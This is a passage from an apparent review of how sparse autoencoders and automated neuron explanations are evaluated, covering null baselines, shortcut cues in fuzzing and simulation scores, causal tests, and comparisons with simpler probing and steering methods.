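The SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights, which would inflate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507). With thousands of latents in each dictionary, this would almost never happen by chance. The pair at 2,782 has an alignment below 0.2 and different explanations, so the two latents may have been matched only because they started out identical. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier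 study that matched Gemma Scope SAEs from neighbouring layers, all trained with the same seed. The 66.6% in the first row is therefore weak evidence that the small SAE had begun to find the reference's features.

Average similarity also needs a null baseline, because the pairing algorithm searches for good matches and will find positive cosines even between random dictionaries. In the 100-dimensional space of the artificial test, a random direction's closest match among 3,200 others has a cosine of about 0.35. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore reports each similarity score next to the score for random dictionaries. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random value.

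### Random latents as a control

A dictionary with thousands of latents offers many chances to find one that correlates with a concept. Researchers can control for this by repeating the experiment with random latents from the same SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* does this for a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of an S&P 500 index fund, which is the size of the price swings that option prices imply. The network isn't a language model, but the setting has the advantage that the researchers could specify the relevant concepts in advance.

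The usual analysis looked successful. It found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds, including the current price, interest rates and moneyness (how far an option's exercise price lies from the market price). Probes on the SAE's latents also predicted four quantities unrelated to moneyness, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 to 0.49 on new data.

The researchers then patched individual latents and compared the effect on the forecast with that of patching random latents. Moneyness latents had 4.49 times the effect of their random controls. The latents for the other four families had no more effect than random latents, and sometimes less. Therefore, neither repeatability nor a successful probe guaranteed that the network relied on a latent.

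Patching one latent at a time can miss a concept that several latents represent together. In a possible example from the same experiment, latents for lagged skew, an earlier measurement of how implied volatility varied between exercise prices, had no more effect than random ones when patched alone. But when patched together with moneyness latents, they produced an interaction that only about 9 of 300 random pairs equalled ($p = 0.030$).

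## Tests of whether explanation scores depend on the explanation

The controls so far replaced the network, the SAE or the latent. Researchers can also test automated interpretability scores by replacing the explanation. If a latent scores 0.84 with its own explanation and about the same with another latent's, the score must come from something other than the explanation, such as how researchers built the test items.

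### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest of the three common tests is simulation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. A simulator, which is another language model, then receives the explanation and some texts and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens of all texts:

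$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, and bars denote averages over all tokens. Doubling every prediction leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

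An SAE latent is zero on nearly every token, so most of the difficulty lies in predicting where it fires at all. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source AI software, introduced two tests that ask only for a yes or a no. In detection, which SAEBench uses, a language model (the scorer) judges from the explanation whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text have marks around them, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Positive items have marks on tokens where the latent fires, and negative items have them elsewhere. A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

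$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes}\mid\text{positive}] + \Pr[\text{no}\mid\text{negative}]\big)$$

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.5, however many items of each kind there are.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. They recommend using the two together, because an explanation that names the right tokens but omits the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

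### Items that give away the answer

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used past fuzzing results for 500 random latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of latents and their test results. The language models that did the scoring averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, and uses neither the explanation nor the text, scored 0.979.

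For example, suppose a latent fires on words for going back, and one positive item contains "retreat". Neuronpedia cuts a 17-token window centered on the latent's strongest activation, so "retreat" is the ninth token. The software marks every token with at least 0.3 times the maximum activation, including "retreat". In a negative item the latent doesn't fire, so the software marks positions at random. But it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so a latent's negative items all have marks in the same places. These almost never include the ninth token.

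The number of marks also helps distinguish positive from negative items. Negative items average 3.6 marks and positive items 1.9, because the software marks only strongly active tokens on positive items but sets the number of marks on negative items by counting every active token. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the results. If the inferred seed is wrong, the marks on negative items were in other positions. With those positions drawn at random, the centre rule scores 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer statistically significant. A drop of about this size is expected, since 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would land on the centre about 21% of the time. The rule that counts marks is firmer evidence that the items reveal the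 answer, because it doesn't depend on the marks' positions.

Chen also derives the highest score that any rule based only on the marks can reach. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of mark patterns on positive and negative items:

$$\text{BA} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big), \qquad \text{TV}(P_+, P_-) = \max_A |P_+(A) - P_-(A)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of patterns. A rule that uses only the marks is defined by the set $A$ of patterns it labels "yes". Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + P_+(A) - P_-(A))$, where $P_+(A) - P_-(A)$ is at most TV. If positive and negative items have the same distribution of marks, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. If they never share a pattern, TV is 1 and some rule scores 1. The centre rule's balanced accuracy of 0.979 implies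 an average TV of at least 0.958 on the rebuilt marks.

One repair the bound suggests is to copy the marks for each negative item from a random positive item for the same latent. Rules that use only the marks would then average 0.5. Chen derived this construction but did not build or score any such items.

Other datasets have different cues. The first four rows below give balanced accuracy and the last gives a correlation:

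| Test items | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict firing on the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

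The centre rule fails on the Gemma windows because they are longer and not centred, though these results cover only 12 latents. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, which rules out this kind of shortcut.

The last row concerns the simulation data that OpenAI published with the paper by Bills and colleagues. The test set for each neuron mixes the texts on which it fires most strongly with random ones. A simulator can therefore earn a positive correlation by recognising which texts are active, without locating the right tokens. Chen separates the two contributions:

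$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{v\,\hat v}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between predicted and true activations within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The variable $v$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. An oracle that predicts each text's true average for every token in that text scores $\sqrt{v}$, which averaged 0.288 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160.

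OpenAI's files list the five most active texts first, so predicting 1 for those and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. Chen found this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so the result is evidence about how the benchmark was built and doesn't suggest that GPT-4 cheated.

### Whether scorers use the cues

Chen searched the fuzzing results for items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models had each judged 16 such items among the first 50 latents on Neuronpedia. Eleven were positive items without a mark at the centre, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were negative items with a mark at the centre, and all three models correctly rejected all five. The models therefore rarely followed the centre cue, although 16 items is a small sample.

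It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They did better on latents where the counting rule did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this may be because latents that fire sharply are easier for both the models and the rule.

Chen then tested whether the position cue changes which latents look best explained. To remove the cue, he cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text with the strongest activation at a random position, and added an equal number of random windows. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers. For 49 latents, Jev's scores on the stored windows had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the new windows, and 0.512 with the scores of a rule that always predicts firing at the centre. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these results did not show that the cue changes how the latents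 rank.

That criterion could miss a moderate effect. Chen tried it on simulated rankings that mixed the position cue with the scores from the new windows, and it first detected the cue at a weight of 0.6. The scores did fall, from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones. The new windows were also longer and more often inactive, so the cue may account for only part of the drop.

A scorer trained on the stored windows is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model to predict where latents fire, and it scored 0.526 on unseen latents. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438.

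Scores on the new windows are also the best evidence that a language model can use explanations. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them between latents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones.

### A pass rule with two conditions

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

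1. The scorer beats every explanation-free rule, from a list chosen in advance, on the same items.
2. With shuffled explanations, the scorer falls to the level of the best such rule or below it.

Jev passes on the new windows. It scored 0.331, while the best rule that predicts firing at the same fixed position for all latents scored 0.015, and shuffling reduced Jev's score to 0.013. The stored fuzzing results fail the first condition because 0.838 is below 0.979.

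A scorer can fail the first condition and still depend on the explanation. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.197, below the 0.227 that a rule based on the order of the texts can reach. With shuffled explanations it scored 0.017, so nearly all of its score came from the explanations. Shuffling tests whether this scorer used the explanation, while the comparison with simple rules tests whether a scorer could have done as well without it. The drop after shuffling is more direct evidence of dependence, and researchers can measure it without guessing which shortcuts the items contain.

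A paraphrase is the opposite control, because the score should stay the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tried this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, another open model. They also repeated the tests with new random draws of the texts on which each latent fires. Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation:

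$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator of the ratio is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one latent's score across repetitions. Ratios below 0.50 are labelled poor, and ratios of 0.75 or higher are labelled good.

| Test | Paraphrase, Pythia | Paraphrase, Apertus | New texts, Pythia | New texts, Apertus |
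|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Simulation and detection pass the paraphrase test, but fuzzing does not, even though it agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study. All three do badly with new texts. For simulation and detection, the ten best-explained latents in one draw of texts overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. A low ICC can also mean that the latents differ little in how well their explanations fit. In either case, one run of the test is a poor basis for choosing individual latents to study.

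### Explanations that are too broad

Shuffling is a lenient control because a shuffled explanation is usually about something unrelated, so even a roughly correct explanation beats it easily. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, test whether a metric can tell a correct explanation from one that is slightly too narrow or too broad. In their example, a neuron fires on pictures of pets. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, while "dog" has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates it. Only a metric that combines precision and recall gives "pet" the highest score.

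Their two checks generalise this example. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds extra labels. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues did.

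Rare latents make the problem worse. Suppose a latent fires on 10 texts in 10,000, and its explanation fits those 10 texts plus 10 others. Over the whole collection, balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because the explanation is wrong about only 10 of the 9,990 inactive texts. F1 is 0.67, because half of the texts the explanation fits are inactive. A detection test with 20 random negatives would have only a 2% chance of including any of the 10 mistakes.

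Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found many such errors in GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, a level that OpenAI had described as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Then they wrote new sentences to fit each explanation and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and the mean F1 was 0.56. Explanations assigned to random neurons had an F1 of 0, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about the neurons, but they were far less accurate than their simulation scores would lead a reader to expect.

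*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing explanations, gives a more recent example. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts generated from that description did not activate it. Texts generated from a narrower explanation, which named the Dart programming language, activated it strongly. This single case was chosen to illustrate the method, but EleutherAI had already found that a significant fraction of explanations failed the same kind of test.

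### Explanations and causal roles

Even an explanation that predicts every activation does not establish what the neuron does. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons have the causal roles their explanations suggest. They chose neurons by their explanations and patched them, replacing their values on one prompt with their values on another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the chosen neurons carry the year, patching in their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, patching the chosen neurons had about as much effect as patching random ones, but neurons with explanations about numbers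 had more effect than random ones.

Part of the problem is that single neurons are poor units of analysis. The researchers found no task on which patching one neuron changed the answer. But neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects than neurons chosen by explanation, so choosing by explanation missed neurons that had a causal role.

Paulo and colleagues later devised a score for the effects of SAE latents. They intervene on a latent while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the text makes an explanation $z$ of the effect:

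$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

When explanations of a latent's effects on the model's output were scored, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random SAE, and real explanations scored higher than random ones. Across latents, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which used separate explanations of the inputs that activate each latent. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description fits the texts on which it fires, and its detection score is only 0.6. A low fuzzing score may therefore mean that researchers tried to explain a latent's inputs when its effects were easier to explain.

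*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection to a newer kind of score, which measures how well another model can reconstruct an activation from a description of it. A description can score well by identifying the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Replacing a true clause about its purpose with a false one changes the score only as much as the new wording changes the reconstruction. Such a score could easily pass the shuffling test, because a description of some other activation would produce the wrong reconstruction. A false claim could still receive full credit.

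## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Random networks, frozen dictionaries and shuffled explanations help researchers find out whether an artifact contains any real information. Someone who wants to catch harmful prompts or change how a model writes needs to know whether the artifact is worth using, which requires comparing it with a competing method.

An artifact can beat a null baseline and still perform much worse than a simpler method. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and steering models towards them, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents detected concepts with a mean AUROC of 0.695. This is well above chance, so the latents carried information about the concepts. But a classifier on word counts reached 0.914, so it would have been the better choice for someone who only wanted to detect concepts.

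Practical tasks also allow researchers to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when no list of true features is available. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argue that if SAEs help people understand networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake.

### Probing under difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing, looking for conditions in which they should help. An ordinary probe has to find a useful direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If an SAE has already separated the activations into meaningful concepts, a probe only has to pick out a few of them, which should be an advantage when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong.

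They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, which now supply the tasks for the sae-probes metric in SAEBench. In one, the probe must tell whether a headline ran on the front page, and in another, whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. They selected the latents for each SAE probe as SAEBench's sparse probing does, but used 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

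A researcher could train many SAE probes and report the best one, but the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated someone who has a set of methods and must choose one before seeing the test data. They call this the "quiver of arrows". If $m_Q$ is the method in set $Q$ with the best AUROC on validation data, then the value of adding SAE probes $S$ to the baselines $B$ is

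$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(m_{B \cup S}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(m_B)$$

When a baseline does best on the validation data, the choice stays the same and $\Delta$ is 0. When an SAE probe does best, $\Delta$ can be positive or negative. For example, an SAE probe might score 0.91 on the validation data, where the best baseline scores 0.90, but only 0.88 on the test data, where the baseline again scores 0.90. Adding the SAE probe then lowers the test score by 0.02.

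With plenty of data and balanced classes, an SAE probe won the validation step on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The other 99 datasets contribute nothing to the average, so the fall comes entirely from the 14 on which the SAE probes had looked best. The difficult conditions did not change the picture:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
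|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped at random | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Translated texts, altered names and similar changes, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

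The last two rows use a direct comparison because the quiver needs validation data that resemble the test data, which isn't the case when labels are flipped or the test set is shifted.

One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. The latent's explanation, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

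The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the baselines included five kinds of classifier and the SAE probes included only one. But Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs of several sizes and replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Advantages that shrank

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than its activation at the last token. This is a sensible way to check whether a concept came up. For the baseline, they also took the highest value of each dimension of the activations across the text.

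Treating both sides alike looks fair, but the treatment suits only one of them. The highest value of a single dimension, unlike that of a latent, says little about any one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues built a more suitable baseline, which learns which tokens to read as well as what to read from them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector $v$ acts as an ordinary probe on each token. The share of datasets on which the SAE probe won changed with the baseline:

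| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and learned weighting | 8.7% |

Someone who saw only the middle row might conclude that SAEs were useful on a fifth of tasks. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins among 46 datasets, so few that the exact rates are uncertain.

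Two other apparent successes involved finding faults in datasets. In one, a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. This weakens the claim that the discovery needed an SAE. However, the researchers ran this baseline after they knew what was wrong with the data, which makes the pattern much easier to recognise.

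The other case was CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and the mismatched sentences were often ungrammatical. Logistic regression also found such sentences. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, the vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Where it differed, the single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences where the vote agreed with the label.

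In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers say their results had become "substantially more negative" since a post a few months earlier.

### Detecting and steering in AxBench

AxBench covers a second use of SAEs, which is to change what a model writes. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's explanations of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had an SAE latent that was supposed to represent it.

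GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain each concept. Methods that need training used 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive. The detection test also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense.

For steering, each method had to make the model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

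$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that gets 2 for the concept and 2 for relevance but 0 for fluency scores 0 overall. This matters because steering hard enough will force almost any concept into the text but turn the text into nonsense. For each representation method, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested it on five others.

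One of the simplest competitors is difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, and uses the result as the concept's direction:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(h^{-})$$

The researcher detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along $w$, and steers by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations. The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

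| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its explanation | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
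| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Detection was poor when they used the latent whose explanation named the concept, but the score rose to 0.917 when they searched the dictionary for the latent that best separated the labelled examples. Much of the SAE's poor detection therefore came from the explanations, since the dictionary usually contained a much better latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE results partly reflect the limits of automated explanations, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

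Choosing better detectors did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe shows even more clearly that good detection doesn't ensure good steering, since it had nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores. Chanin's deliberately shuffled SAE had shown that a latent can detect well even when its direction is useless, and the same gap appears in AxBench with artifacts that nobody damaged on purpose.

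The methods' detection scores differ little. Word counts do well because GPT-4o mini, when told to include a concept, tends to use the concept's vocabulary. Even difference-in-means beats word counts by only 0.028. The average gap is much larger for steering, but it varies by concept. Difference-in-means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, so the SAE did better on a substantial minority.

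### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that released Gemma Scope, reported testing probes on SAE latents on one task that matters for safety. They wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests in user prompts. They hoped that a probe on only a few latents would generalise better to new kinds of prompt, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data.

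The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts, some of them wrapped in jailbreaks. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test also included harmless prompts designed to look harmful, such as one that contains a dangerous request but only asks the model to put it in capital letters.

The result was the opposite of what they had expected. An ordinary linear probe was close to perfect even on the new prompts. Probes on a single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe and were almost perfect on prompts like those in training, but they lost more accuracy on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation. Training them further on chats helped, but not enough to match the linear probe.

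The linear probe scored near the maximum, so the SAE could at best have matched it. Smith and colleagues would have accepted a close result from a method that worked differently. They were worried because a useful direction for harmful intent existed and no SAE latent matched it. They give two possible reasons. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE was working properly and the probe had combined many concepts. Or the model may have such a concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

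The SAE also helped the team find a flaw in the linear probe's training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed several such formatting differences before training any probe. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned these differences and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, but they accept that simpler methods might have found it, as such methods did for Kantamneni and colleagues.

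The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because several other groups had also found negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, and the few clear successes were in rather narrow settings. They write that their own experiment would not have been enough to justify the decision. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform simpler methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour.

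### Choosing latents by their effects

The AxBench results on steering drew the most direct replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the benchmark used the wrong latents. They distinguish between latents that respond to certain words in the input and latents that promote certain words in the output. To find out which words a latent promotes, they multiply its direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token predictions, and take the 20 tokens with the highest values. They then run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") with and without a strong boost to the latent:

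$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{boosted}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A latent with a high output score makes the model more likely to write the words its direction points to.

Few latents both respond to a set of words and promote them. One latent in an early layer responds to the word "primary", but boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. Another, in a late layer, promotes "hair" without responding to that word, and boosting it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The rarity of latents that do both would explain why choosing the best detectors in AxBench did not improve steering.

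Arad and colleagues then dropped latents with low output scores and ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is about right measured from the score that Wu and colleagues reported. But their own SAE scores were already higher than that before they dropped any latents. Selection raised those unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total rise must have come from some other difference in how the two groups steered.

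Dropping latents may also make the test easier. Each AxBench concept belongs to a latent, so removing a latent may remove its concept from the average, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all 500 concepts. In a separate random sample of latents, even a much lower cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. If the AxBench average covers only the remaining concepts, it is evidence that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify them in advance, but not that an SAE can steer towards most of the concepts a user might want.

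*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose and label SAE latents, and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. The result suggests that the dictionaries contained better latents than the ones Wu and colleagues had used, but the method loses the main attraction of SAEs, that they need no labels. LoRA was also well behind prompting in the original AxBench results.

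Later work supports the view that the choice of latents matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for producing it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone how hard a researcher must push a latent to get a fixed effect. The similarity between a latent's direction and those of its neighbours partly predicted this, with a rank correlation of at most 0.546 in absolute value. The prediction was weaker in deep layers, where many latents needed a harder push than the experiment allowed.

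### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) instead accept the negative results but dispute their scope. They point out that probing, steering and unlearning all start from a concept the researcher has already named, whereas in other tasks the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might want to know which properties of a headline make people click on it, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. Surprise is a familiar concept, for instance, but a researcher might not have guessed that it predicts clicks.

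Some researchers argue that SAEs are at a disadvantage when the concept is known. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, so a classifier on its latents has less information to use than one on the activations. Prompting steers language models well because developers train them to follow instructions. But an SAE can produce thousands of candidate concepts without any labels, which a logistic regression cannot do because it needs labels for a specific concept before training.

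The distinction fits the evidence well. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team both noticed unexpected faults in their data by looking at latents, even though their SAE probes performed poorly. But other methods can also be used for discovery. A language model can read a thousand headlines and suggest what the popular ones have in common, and a researcher can look at the texts on which an ordinary probe is most active. A list of plausible concepts from an SAE only shows that the method produces hypotheses. Showing that it is worth using requires comparing how many correct hypotheses each method produces for the same effort.

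The disagreement over supervised baselines is partly about what it would mean for an SAE to do worse than one. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, commented under the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

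Another reader of the post by Smith and colleagues imagined a model whose concept of "harmful" differs slightly from the benchmark's definition. A good SAE would learn the model's concept and so score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the SAE's latent might better predict what the model will do. The reader proposed testing this by predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

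These objections defend the claim that latents correspond to something real in the network, but not the claim that a practitioner should use SAEs to detect harmful prompts. The supervised comparison is fair for that purpose because the practitioner can collect labels. In AxBench, each labelled example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent.

Marks thinks interpretability has its best chance where labels cannot isolate the unwanted concept. One example is a classifier like the biased one in SAEBench's SCR test, trained on biographies in which profession and gender always go together. More data of the same kind cannot separate the two cues. But a person who reads explanations of the latents the classifier relies on could delete the ones concerned with gender, without using any gender labels. Marks and his colleagues had earlier shown that this works.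 However, deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which lowered his confidence that the method would succeed on a harder problem.

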